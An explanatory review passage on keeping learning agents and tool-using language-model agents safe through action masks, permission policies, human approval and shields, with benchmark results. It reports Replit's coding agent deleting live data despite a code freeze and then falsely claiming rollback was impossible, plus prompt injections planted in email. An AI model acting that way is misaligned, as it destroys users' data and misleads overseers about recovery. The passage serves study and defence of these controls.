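The agent also had to change its continuous settings in fixed increments, up to a maximum step size, and could not switch chillers on and off more than once every two hours. In total, Luo and colleagues wrote 59 constraints on the agent's actions, which the software could guarantee were met, and 24 on future sensor readings, for which it had to rely on predictions. Even a coarse grid of settings gave about 10 million combinations, and the action constraints cut these to about 100,000.

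The constraints mattered a great deal because the reward was minus the energy used. Without them, an agent could have scored very well by turning off the cooling.

Within the limits, the agent explored 5% of the time, or about 14 decisions in a full day. When exploring, it favoured permitted actions that looked promising but whose results were uncertain, rather than picking uniformly at random. Luo and colleagues alternated the agent with the existing rule-based controller each day for three months at each site, and compared hours with similar weather and demand. The agent used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and kept to the sensor limits about as well as the existing controller. The team had no time to test the system with individual safeguards removed, so it is unclear how much of the safety came from the fixed limits.

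More recent work also favours correcting actions over penalising them. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes an agent that first learned to imitate existing control. Software then corrected its unsafe actions. The agent broke temperature limits far less often than agents steered by reward adjustments, and still saved substantial power. The paper that recounts the criticism of Google also cites energy savings of 14–21% in a production data centre, from an agent trained on recorded data. *LC-Opt* (2025), a simulated benchmark for supercomputer cooling, calls it infeasible to develop new control strategies on a live machine costing millions of dollars, and its developers build the guardrails in simulation first.

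### Prohibitions that no reward can outweigh

If an operator set a 52°F limit on a cooling agent's water temperature, they would probably want to reconsider it if running at 53°F could save a lot of money. But *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) argues that for some acts, an AI system should not weigh the benefits at all.

If an AI concludes that killing millions of people would best serve its goals, that is evidence that its goals are wrong, because wrong goals are far more likely than designers who want this outcome. The same reasoning applies to smaller disasters. If a database agent calculates that deleting every customer record would maximise its reward, the reward is probably faulty.

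Barrington adds that such a prohibition reduces learning very little, because the forbidden acts are almost never the best ones. This argument is persuasive for a short list of extreme acts, but much less so for a limit of 52°F, which could easily exclude a good setting.

In Barrington's model, the agent ranks actions first by how much they are expected to violate a duty, and by their value only to break ties. No reward can therefore make up for a worse expected violation. If a violation instead carried a penalty of a million points, a reward of two million would outweigh it.

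The main difficulty with fixed limits is how to handle risk, an objection that philosophers including Frank Jackson and Michael Smith have raised against absolute moral rules. A rule that forbids only acts that are certain to kill allows very dangerous ones, but one that forbids any risk of killing also forbids driving to the supermarket. Similarly, a limit that forbids any risk of losing data on a live system would forbid even restarting a server, which carries a tiny chance of data loss.

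Barrington's answer is to round expected weights. If one death has a weight of −1 and expected weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, a 1% risk of killing one person comes to −0.01, which rounds to zero, so the agent may take that risk for a good enough reason. A 10% risk comes to −0.1 and remains forbidden, as does a 1% risk of killing a thousand people, which comes to −10.

Rounding makes the rule usable but gives odd results. In Barrington's example, a man aims a revolver at someone, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, firing will kill that person, but not firing will lead to many other deaths. If any other chamber is next, firing will only frighten the person. A man who knew the chamber was loaded would be forbidden to shoot, and one who knew it was empty would have no reason to. Yet a man who doesn't know should shoot, because a 1% risk rounds to zero.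 Barrington accepts this as a consequence of taking duties seriously. It is awkward for engineers, because an agent under such a rule could do better by skipping a safety check whose result might forbid the action.

Barrington suggests two ways to train such an agent. One is to penalise it for taking an unacceptable risk even when the outcome is good, though, like any penalty, this cannot prevent the first attempt. The other is to split the system into a maximiser that proposes actions and a vetoer that blocks the unacceptable ones, so that the maximiser can act only through the vetoer. The vetoer is close to a mask, and like a mask it can block only the dangers it recognises.

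### Hazards that nobody listed

Luo and colleagues found that facility managers can easily tell whether a situation breaks a rule, but find it very hard to list every rule in advance. The managers had never needed a list because they applied many of the rules by judgement. Even with 83 constraints, the team had to keep revising the list after the agent started work.

One response is to list the actions the agent may take and forbid everything else, including actions nobody thought of. This works for 12 settings with known ranges, but it is much harder when an agent can type any command. A permitted range can also still contain a hazard that nobody knows about.

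A correct list can also fail because of bad measurements. Luo and colleagues found sensors that had stuck, jumped or drifted, and some that used different units from the constants in the constraints. In one case, the water supply had an upper limit of 45°F, and a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the supply sensor. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which saved energy and stayed within the limit because the supply sensor read exactly 45°F. But if the supply sensor had been the faulty one, the same behaviour would have pushed the water past the real limit, because running right at a limit leaves no margin for measurement error.

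### Permitted actions that add up to harm

A limit on each step doesn't limit the total. An agent limited to changes of 1°F per step can still go from 40 to 52°F in an hour. Likewise, the load balancer's hedged requests can overwhelm the servers even if each one is permitted.

Barrington notes the same weakness in the rounding rule. An agent could split a forbidden act into 100 permitted ones, each with a 1% chance of killing someone. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one death is

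1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

The proposed fix is to track the risk the agent has already taken and allow it less risk from then on. Engineers can do something similar by capping duplicates per minute or total change per hour, but they have to know which quantity to add up.

Rules about timing can also create hazards. The two-hour rule protects chillers from frequent switching, but an agent that switches one off may be unable to switch it back on if the building heats up. Before switching one off, the agent must predict whether the remaining chillers can cope for the next two hours, while its other decisions need a forecast of only 5 to 15 minutes. Luo and colleagues moved this decision from the learned model to hand-written rules.

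### When the mask removes the best action

A mask that is too strict causes a problem that is harder to notice. Suppose the fourth action in the earlier example is safe and would save 5% more energy than any other. The agent will never choose it in the states where the mask applies, so it will never receive the reward that would reveal the mistake. The action's score gets no updates from those states, and the agent's [records will contain no results for it there](#). The operator misses the extra 5% saving for as long as the mask stays in place, while the agent appears to be performing perfectly.

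Luo and colleagues ran into this several times. Some combinations of constraints left the agent with no permitted action, which was easy to spot because control went back to the old controller. They found other cases only by comparing the agent's decisions with those of the old controller, which had been taking actions that the agent would have chosen if the constraints had allowed them. The team worked with Trane, the company that supplied the building controls, to relax those constraints. They could do so because the old controller, working under different rules, had already tried the forbidden actions on the same equipment. Where no such record exists, someone has to decide whether to loosen the limit without knowing what will happen.

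## Permission rules for agents that act through software tools

An action mask requires a list of possible actions, but a language-model agent has no such list because it writes its commands as text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20, or 10^100, possible 20-token commands, too many for engineers to go through and rule out the dangerous ones. They can't mask individual words either, since "delete" is harmless in a search for customers who want to delete their accounts. Differently worded commands can also have the same effect. In SQL, a database query language, more than one statement will empty a table.

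Engineers therefore check the agent's actions at the tool call, the structured message an agent sends to operate a piece of software. A tool call contains the tool's name, such as "send_email", and arguments, such as a recipient and the message text. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for checking there. An agent affects the outside world only through its tools, and a program can compare a name and some arguments with a rule much more easily than it can judge a model's reasoning.

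### From proposed call to decision

Suppose a company's support agent has a tool that runs queries on the customer database. A customer writes that she has moved, and the agent proposes a call that would change her address in production. Software between the model and the tool holds the call and looks up which agent is making it and for whom, which table it would affect, whether that table is in production or in a staging environment, and whether the operation is a read, a write or a deletion. It then compares the answers with a policy like this one:

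| Operation | Staging environment | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Read customer records | Allow | Allow |
| Change a customer record | Allow | Ask a person |
| Delete records or tables | Allow | Refuse |
| Anything else | Refuse | Refuse |

An employee compares the new address with the customer's message and approves it before the tool runs. If the agent next proposes to delete what looks like a duplicate account, the software refuses and returns an error message with the reason. The agent can then do something else, such as flagging the account for staff.

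*Agentao* (2026), a framework for running such agents, defines the decision as a function

D: T × A × Σ × P → {allow, prompt, deny}

where T is the set of tools, A the possible arguments, Σ the current state of the run and P the policy. "Prompt" here means asking a person. The model's explanation of why the call is a good idea is not among the inputs. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, apply the same principle to facts. Their software takes them from the database and from a log of earlier events, so an agent can't satisfy a rule about customer consent simply by writing that the customer has consented.

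### Credentials and text matching

The software still has to work out whether a query deletes data. The simplest way is to search the query's text for dangerous words, but a rule against "delete" would block a harmless search for customers who want to delete their accounts. It would also allow any statement that empties a table with a different keyword.

A narrow credential avoids the problem. Engineers can give the tool a database account that can only read the customer table. The database has to interpret every statement to run it, so it checks the account's permissions against the operation itself, however the statement is worded. In the example, the agent's tool would use a read-only account. A separate approval service would hold a second account that can change records, and would use it only after an employee had agreed. No account available to the agent could delete anything in production,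 so the database would reject a deletion even if a bug in the policy software let it through.

Such permissions are coarse, however. An account that can correct one address can usually also overwrite every address with a blank, which is about as bad as deleting them. Engineers can add a rule that limits how many rows each call can change, or replace the general query tool with a narrow one that takes a customer number and a new address and can change only that customer's record.

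General-purpose tools are hard to govern for the same reason. Sankar and colleagues wrote a description of each tool's effects, and their software stopped any call whose effect it could not determine, such as a general shell command. Such calls made up 13% of those it stopped during attacks in one of their two test sets.

### Stating a limit and enforcing it

A developer can also write the limit into the prompt, for example "Never delete production data." The model receives this instruction as more input text, so it only makes a forbidden call less likely, while a permission rule that refuses the call prevents it from running. An agent that breaks the instruction in one task out of 1,000 and carries out 200 tasks a day will break it about once every five days.

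*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents break rules across 207 tasks involving airline bookings, retail orders, and work with files, documents and a terminal. In one condition, the agents were given the rules in words and nothing enforced them. Depending on which of four language models they used, agents got through 58–82% of the airline tasks without breaking a rule, 86–90% of the retail tasks, and 42–56% of the rest. Claude Opus 4.6, the largest of the four, still broke the rules 11 times in 50 airline tasks. The paper did not test agents without the written rules, so we can't tell how much the rules helped.

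In July 2025, a coding agent sold by Replit ran destructive commands on a customer's live data. The customer, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a business community for software companies, was building an app with the agent in a 12-day experiment. According to SaaStr's own account, the agent had direct access to the production database during development. Lemkin's team had assumed that the preview and development versions had their own databases, but there was only one. The agent ran the destructive commands after some queries returned no results. Lemkin had imposed a freeze on code changes and repeated it many times, including eleven warnings in capital letters, but the warnings did not change what the agent's credentials permitted, and it kept changing code.

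The agent then generated messages falsely stating that a rollback was impossible. In a post of 18 July that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the app was a demonstration containing real data, and Lemkin lost around 100 hours of work. Because the data could be recovered, the deletion was not a trap in the formal sense, but a user who believed the agent's messages might never have tried the rollback. Operators need a way to check their backups without going through the agent.

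Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable" on 20 July and wrote that it "should never be possible". Over the weekend, his team had started to separate development databases from production databases automatically. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that the separation appeared first as a test version. According to NDTV, Masad also pointed to one-click restoration from backups, announced a mode for planning with the agent without risking code, and promised a refund and an investigation.

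According to Replit's current documentation, its agent can edit the development database, while the published app has a separate production database. When the user publishes, changes to the development database's structure, including deleted columns and tables, carry over to production. The agent can no longer wipe live data directly, but a user who publishes without looking at the changes could still lose a column of it.

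### AgentSpec: fixed rules with a trigger and a check

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for writing permission rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, one or more conditions to check, and a response. In one of their examples, the trigger is a proposed bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action, or send the problem back to the model for another attempt. Checking the conditions takes about 3 milliseconds for a coding agent whose tasks last 25 seconds on average.

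Wang and colleagues tested the system in three settings. For coding agents, they used 750 risky requests, 30 for each of 25 kinds of danger. The agent proposed running code in 422 cases. Leaving out two categories in which its code did not contain the relevant flaw, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they judged them harmless, so about one alarm in six was unnecessary. The rule against deleting sensitive files was not tested, because the agent declined all 30 of those requests.

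In a simulated household, an agent without rules carried out 79% of the requests that would break something and 69% of those that would damage property. With the rules, it carried out no dangerous requests in any of ten hazard categories, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A single rule, which allowed pouring only onto objects on a list of things that may get wet, covered 96 of the dangerous requests. In the third setting, a self-driving system obeyed the law in all eight scenarios where it had previously broken it.

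Wang and colleagues had descriptions of the dangers when they wrote these rules. Their results therefore show that the language can express the right rules, but are weaker evidence that a rule writer will think of them. When they had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from a few examples, those rules caught 87% of the remaining risky code. Some were too narrow and protected only the files named in the examples. Others were too broad, including one that banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a houseplant.

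### Progent: rules that change with the task

AgentSpec's rules stay the same from task to task. Shi and colleagues wanted each task to have only the permissions it needs, so in Progent a language model writes a new policy from each user request. The policy lists the permitted tools and sets conditions on their arguments. Progent checks prohibitions before permissions and blocks any tool call that matches no rule.

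In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the policy permits only a search for that email. The list turns out to include summarising recent emails and posting the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent needs more tools. The language model proposes a new policy P′, and a logic solver compares it with the old policy P. If A(P) is the set of calls that P permits, the new policy takes effect automatically when

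A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that it permits nothing new. Otherwise, it needs approval. Suppose one of the emails contains text, planted by an attacker, that directs the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Nothing in the policy permits sending email, so the forwarding call fails, while the summary still goes out.

Planted instructions of this kind are called prompt injections, and Shi and colleagues tested Progent against two sets of them. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, chat and office work, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, which covers ten kinds of agent, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools with names and descriptions that closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

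Progent's results probably overstate how well it would prevent mistakes that an agent makes while exploring. The attacks, which relied on the agent following a planted instruction, mostly needed a tool that had no place in the task, whereas an exploratory mistake is likely to use a tool that the task needs, such as by writing an incorrect value to the right table. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the related objection that Progent's firm guarantees depend on people writing correct and complete policies by hand, which is error-prone.

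### How many tasks the rules cost

He and colleagues also compared the prompt-only agents with four kinds of enforcement. NeMo Guardrails uses a second language model to judge each call. AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts check calls against written rules. In Soteria, their own system, the agent first writes a plan, a theorem prover checks the plan against the rules, and a monitor then blocks any call that breaks them. After a refusal, the agent can look in the plan for another way to finish. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 on the 114 retail tasks were:

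| Method | Tasks completed | Completed without a violation | Violations | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt only | 61 | 53 | 17 | $0.37 |
| NeMo Guardrails | 49 | 44 | 16 | $0.35 |
| AgentSpec | 51 | 43 | 13 | $0.38 |
| Agent Behavioral Contracts | 40 | 34 | 13 | $0.36 |
| Soteria | 103 | 103 | 0 | $0.64 |

With the three existing safeguards, the agent completed 10 to 21 fewer tasks and still broke rules. Soteria's large gain comes from the plan, which gives the agent steps for completing the task as well as limits. On the 43 tasks with files, documents and a terminal, the agent completed fewer tasks with Soteria (8, down from 13), but the number completed without a violation rose from 5 to 8.

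Soteria's developers ran this comparison themselves, and its perfect record follows from its design, because the monitor enforces the same rules they used to count violations. They also corrected some rules and added others while checking the results. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on tool calls, avoids this circularity by counting violations with a separate set of hand-written rules. Sankar and colleagues used a language model as a second check, but it was one of the models being tested, so it judged some of its own work. It found apparent policy violations in 9.7% of episodes without their software and 6.5% with it, even though the software had approved every call in those episodes. Some of these were the judge's errors, and others broke requirements missing from the formal rules.

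The wording of a refusal also affects how many tasks agents complete. In Sankar and colleagues' customer-service tests, agents completed 72.7% of tasks without enforcement. With enforcement, they completed 68.9% when the software reported only that a call had not run, and they often repeated the same call. When the message also gave the broken rule and a hint, they completed 70.9%, and the difference from the rate without enforcement was small enough to be due to chance.

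The losses were much larger when permissions did not fit the work. In a second test, Sankar and colleagues gave agents in seven lines of business permission to read but not to write. The success rate of direct prompt injection attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecoms, where tasks rarely needed writes, agents completed as many as before. Losses were smaller when policies fit each task. *Sapien* (2026), another system that generates a policy for each task, lost between one and five of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, in some cases because the policy left out a tool that the agent needed for reading.

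A refusal can also come too late. If an agent cancels a customer's old order and the software then blocks the replacement, the customer is left with no order. This is one reason He and colleagues give for checking a whole plan before the first call.

### When people stop reading the requests

The "ask a person" option depends on someone reading the request. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls a day, one of them harmful, and the rules send that call and 5% of the harmless ones to an employee. The employee gets about 51 requests a day, and 50 of them are harmless. The employee could easily start approving everything, including the harmful call. This is known as approval fatigue.

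Shi and colleagues argue that asking a person to approve every call takes too much effort and defeats the purpose of having an agent. In their AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy changes needed approval. When they simulated the worst possible reviewer with a program that approved every request, attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time, compared with 0% when a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion. Careless approval did little damage there, presumably because the language model that wrote the policies rarely proposed a harmful expansion. In the database example, the employee is the only barrier to a bad write, so careless approval would remove all protection.

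Engineers can reduce the number of approval requests by granting standing permission for routine calls that are easy to reverse. They can also limit the damage from a hasty approval by narrowing what it covers. In LeanGuard, an approval covers one call with exact arguments, so approving one new address can't authorise another. The approval lapses after one use or if the relevant data has changed since the person saw it. People have to give more approvals when each one is this narrow.

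### Tools and effects that nobody foresaw

Someone has to write the rules for each tool. He et al. needed a few hours for each of three sets of tasks, and Sankar et al. reviewed descriptions of 199 tools for their second test. When a company adds a tool, a policy that blocks unknown calls will make it unusable until someone writes a rule, while a broad permission may cover it before anyone has considered what it can do. The guarantees also hold only if every call that matters passes through the check. An agent's replies to people do not pass through it, and in customer service and travel, attacks whose harm lay in the reply itself still succeeded in 30% of episodes with LeanGuard running.

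A rule that is suitable for a tool under normal conditions can also allow an unsafe call when conditions change. Engineers may reasonably let an agent restart one of ten servers without asking, because the other nine can handle the traffic. If eight of those nine are already down, the same call, with the same arguments and credential, leaves a single server to handle everything.

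## Checking each action against a model of its consequences

A shield is a component that uses a model of the system to check whether an action could lead to an unsafe state, and blocks or replaces the action if it could. It can catch an action that is dangerous only because of the system's current state, such as restarting one server when most of the others are down.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, proposed generating shields automatically. Engineers write a safety rule and an abstract model of the system, and software computes which actions are safe in each state. The agent then learns by trial and error as usual, but from its first step it can choose only among the safe actions.

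### A shield worked out by hand

Suppose a service runs on four servers. At each step, the agent either takes one server down to install an update or brings one back. One running server may also crash during the step. The safety rule is that at least one server must always be running. Engineers write such rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time:

G (servers running ≥ 1)

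where G means "at every step from now on".

The model has five states, one for each number of running servers. It leaves out queue lengths, response times and everything else that doesn't bear on the rule. For each action, it lists what could happen without saying how likely it is:

| Servers running | After taking one down | After bringing one back | Actions the shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|
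| 4 | 3 or 2 | 4 or 3 | Both |
| 3 | 2 or 1 | 4 or 3 | Bring one back |
| 2 | 1 or 0 | 3 or 2 | Bring one back |
| 1 | 0 | 2 or 0 | None is safe |
| 0 | Rule already broken | Rule already broken | |

With one server running, a crash stops the service before the second server is ready.

Software fills in the last column by treating the table as a game the agent plays against its environment. The agent picks an action, and then the environment picks whichever outcome is worse for the agent. The agent loses if no server is running.

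The calculation works backwards from state 0, which is lost. In state 1, both actions can lead to 0, so state 1 is lost too. In state 2, bringing a server back leads to state 2 or 3, neither of which is lost. States 3 and 4 also have an action that avoids the lost states, so no other states are lost. The winning states are 2, 3 and 4, and the shield allows an action only if all its outcomes are winning states.

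Looking only one step ahead would instead allow the agent to take a server down in state 3, because that leaves two running, or one if another crashes, and the rule holds either way. But with one server left, the agent has no action that is sure to keep the service up.

Some rules depend on the past. If engineers also forbid taking servers down two steps in a row, the number of running servers is no longer enough to tell which actions are safe. Software therefore translates the rule into an automaton, a small machine that records the part of the past needed to apply the rule, which here is whether the last action took a server down. The game then has states such as "three running, and the last action took one down".

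This works for rules where any violation can be confirmed after a finite number of steps. "Every server eventually gets its update" doesn't meet this condition, because a missing update could still arrive later.

### Before the choice or after it

Engineers can put a shield before or after the agent's decision. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, so it is an action mask computed from a model. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the chosen action if it is unsafe. *It's Time to Play Safe* (2020), which extends shields to systems with timing rules, requires that a post-shielded system satisfy the safety rule and that the shield replace an action only when safety would otherwise be in danger.

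Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, compare the practical drawbacks of pre-shields and post-shields. A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a mask, while a post-shield works with any algorithm but can bias what the agent learns. Suppose the agent proposes taking a server down when three are running, and the shield brings one back instead. If the training software records the result under the agent's original proposal, the agent learns that taking servers down increases capacity.

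The engineers also have to choose the substitute action. It can be a fixed one, such as braking or doing nothing, if that is safe in the current state. It can also be the least risky action available, or the safe action the agent rates highest, which interferes least with the learned policy.

### Allowing a small risk

In the example, at most one server can crash at each step. If the model also included the possibility that all four crash at once, every state would be lost and the shield would have no safe action to offer. Real systems nearly always have some such possibility, so engineers often use a probabilistic shield, which tolerates small risks. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of action a in state s as

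risk(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × V(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and T gives their probabilities. V(s′) is the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s′ if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. The shield allows the action if its risk is at most a threshold δ. If every action exceeds δ, it allows the least risky one.

Suppose the chance of a crash is 1% per step. From two or more running servers, the agent can stay safe indefinitely by bringing servers back, so V is 0. From one server, V is 0.01. The risk of taking a server down is therefore

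with three running: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

with two running: 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0199

With δ at 0.001, the shield allows the first and blocks the second.

However, small permitted risks add up, as they do with fixed limits on each step. If the agent takes a server down 10,000 times when three are running, the service has about a 63% chance of stopping at some point. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that the common probabilistic shields, which judge each action separately, do not guarantee any limit on the overall risk.

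Heck and colleagues prove that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state system where no shield can both keep the overall risk within the limit and leave alone every policy that already does so. When the limit is zero, the shield in the worked example does both.

Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, and each room has a safe action and one that is certain to cause disaster. The limit is a 50% chance of disaster. A policy that takes the disastrous action in only one of the rooms meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both causes disaster every time. The shield observes the agent in only one room, so it can't tell what the agent would have done in the other. If it blocks the disastrous action in the first room, it interferes with the policy that takes it only there, which meets the limit. If it allows the action there, it has to block it in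 the second room to enforce the limit, and this interferes with the policy that takes it only in the second.

Any shield must therefore assume something about the room it doesn't observe. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield that assumes the safest behaviour there. It adds up how much riskier the agent's choices have been than the safest ones available, weighting each by the probability of reaching it, and intervenes when the total exceeds the limit. In the example, the total is 50% in either room, so the shield allows both disastrous actions and the agent exceeds the limit. Their pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour in the unobserved room and blocks both actions. It guarantees that the agent stays within the limit, but in their experiments it permitted the same actions as a shield that tolerates no risk.

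They also built shields from records of the agent's choices. Such a shield starts by allowing only the safest actions, then checks the agent's other choices one at a time. It allows a choice if the most dangerous policy the shield would then permit still meets the limit. In the two-room example, it allows whichever disastrous action comes first in the records and blocks the other. An online version collects the records as the agent runs. It blocks each new choice the first time and sometimes allows it from the next episode on.

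Heck and colleagues compared these shields in simulations. The results for agents trained without regard to safety included:

| Shield | Power management (limit 5%): unsafe outcomes | Actions allowed | Drone delivery (limit 20%): unsafe outcomes | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | All | 24.0% | All |
| No risk tolerated | 0% | 77.1% | 0% | 20.7% |
| Threshold on each action | 47.9% | Nearly all | 24.0% | Nearly all |
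| Built from existing records | 5.0% | 84.8% | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Built online | 4.7% | 83.9% | 16.0% | 53.8% |

In these two cases, the threshold on each action was no better than having no shield. The shields built from records met the limits and left the agent more freedom than the shield that tolerated no risk. The slowest shield handled about 700 queries a second, which is fast enough for a cooling plant but not for a controller that makes 1,000 decisions a second. The guarantees assume that the engineers know every transition probability exactly.

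### Correcting a continuous action

*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes a "safety layer" for continuous actions, such as set-points. The layer is a short calculation between the policy and the equipment that changes each action as little as needed to keep a measured quantity below its limit.

Let c be the current reading, C its upper limit and a the proposed action. The layer predicts the next reading with a linear model:

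next reading ≈ c + g·a

Here g measures how strongly each part of the action changes the reading. A small neural network computes g from the state. Dalal and colleagues train this network on recorded steps by minimising the squared difference between the predicted and actual readings.

If the prediction is within the limit, the action goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the layer needs the closest action a* whose prediction is within the limit. The shortest way to reduce g·a is to move directly against g, so a* = a − λg for some positive number λ. To change the action as little as possible, the layer moves it just far enough for the prediction to equal the limit:

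c + g·(a − λg) = C

Solving for λ, and setting it to 0 when no correction is needed, gives

λ = max(0, (g·a + c − C) / (g·g))

a* = a − λg

Suppose a processor is at 80°C, its limit is 100°C, and each unit of extra work adds 10 degrees. The agent proposes 3 units, which would bring the temperature to 110°C. Then λ = (30 + 80 − 100)/100 = 0.1, and a* = 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 2 units, which brings the temperature to exactly 100°C.

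If two kinds of work add 10 and 5 degrees per unit, a proposal of 2 units of each would also lead to 110°C. Then λ = 10/125 = 0.08, and the layer reduces the amounts to 1.2 and 1.6. It cuts the first kind more because each unit of it raises the temperature more.

If there are several limits, the layer computes a λ for each and applies only the correction with the largest λ. This is exact if at most one limit requires a correction at a time. Dalal and colleagues consider that assumption reasonable for an object avoiding obstacles, because only one obstacle is nearest. The assumption can fail in a cooling plant. If reducing the water flow relieves the pressure but raises the temperature, and both are at their limits, correcting one will breach the other. Dalal and colleagues suggest combining such limits into one signal, but they tried this only with two limits on their simplest task.

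They tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two, the agent moved a ball towards a changing target, along a line in one task and inside a cube in the other. In the remaining two, it steered a spaceship between walls. The network needed just 10 hidden units. Over ten training runs per task, agents with the safety layer never broke a limit, while agents penalised for approaching the boundary broke limits in many episodes. In the spaceship tasks, only the agents with the layer learned to reach the target, because the others kept hitting walls and starting again.

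This count of zero excludes the data collection. To train the linear model, Dalal and colleagues first ran 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, ending an episode whenever the agent broke a limit. They argue that real plants already have such records, since a conservative backup controller takes over when conditions get close to unsafe. Records from a cautious operator may be less useful, though. When they used one random action for a whole episode instead of a new one at each step, the model's predictions improved but the safety layer performed worse.

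The layer also predicts only one step ahead. A fast-moving spaceship can't stop in one step, so the researchers set the limits slightly inside the real walls. This works when an action's effects are short-lived, but it would not have caught the problem with three running servers, where the dangerous action breaks no limit at the next step.

### Replacement, projection and masking

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) compares three ways of keeping an agent's actions safe. Suppose an agent would add 3 units of work, but only 0 to 2 units are safe. Action projection picks the nearest safe action, which is 2. Action replacement uses either a random safe action, perhaps 0.7, or a preset one, such as 0. Action masking limits the agent to the safe range before it chooses.

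Krasowski and colleagues reserve the term "provably safe" for methods with a hard guarantee. The check may reject some safe actions but must never approve an unsafe one, so its model has to cover all of the real system's possible behavior that is relevant to safety. The safety layer doesn't meet this standard, and they list it among methods with probabilistic guarantees.

Their benchmark tested five learning algorithms on two simulated tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) in two dimensions. All the provably safe methods kept the system safe. Action replacement performed best on average, even though the substitute action may have little to do with the one the agent chose.

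Penalizing the agent each time the check intervened improved performance further. The check already prevented the accidents, so the penalty only had to teach the agent to propose safe actions itself. Both tasks are small and have well-understood physics, so the ranking may differ for an industrial plant or a server cluster.

### Where the model comes from

All these methods seem circular. An agent explores because nobody knows exactly what its actions do, but a shield requires someone to know already which actions lead to danger.

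The shield often requires much less information than the agent is trying to learn. The server model doesn't include which timeout gives users the fastest replies, so the agent can find that out by trial while the shield keeps enough servers running. But someone still has to know how the servers can fail and how an update affects them.

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume that engineers know which transitions are possible but not how probable they are. As the agent explores, software counts the outcomes of each action and estimates a range for each probability. It periodically uses those ranges to compute a new shield.

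The ranges are wide when there is little data. If an action's risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, whereas an optimistic one uses the 10% figure and allows it. Blocking is more cautious, but it prevents the agent from collecting data that might show the true risk is 10%.

Brorholt and colleagues found that a cautious shield could cut the agent off from large parts of the environment, including safe ones. They therefore let the agent ignore the shield on the 5% of steps when it explores at random. In two of their five test environments, agents that had to obey the shield on every step missed better routes. On a live system, this exception would bring back the danger of random exploration unless engineers separately masked the catastrophic actions.

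The researchers also varied how many steps ahead the shield calculates risk. In one environment, an agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well and must not fall in. The final policies performed as follows:

| Steps ahead | Average reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |

Without a shield, 99.2% of episodes were unsafe. In another environment, the agent chose between two roads, each 100 steps long. When the shield calculated risk for 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the more rewarding road and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. When it calculated risk for 100 steps or more, the agent took the safe road and no episodes were unsafe.

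The timing of updates also affected how much the agent explored. In the gravity environment, updating the shield every 250 episodes produced policies with no unsafe episodes but an average reward of −2.32. With updates every 2,000 episodes, the average reward was 12.92 and 8.2% of episodes were unsafe. Updating more often didn't always make the agent safer, though. In an environment where an ant must get past a predator, updating every 250 episodes led to a worse reward and more unsafe episodes than updating every 1,500 (9.7% unsafe against 3.7%).

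A robust shield can even keep an agent on a dangerous route. In a simulation of an aircraft avoiding another plane, 8.3% of flights under the final policy were unsafe, although the shield's threshold was 5%. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent found an imperfect route early and flew it often. The shield's risk estimates were narrow for that route and wide for everything else, so it rated the familiar route as less risky.

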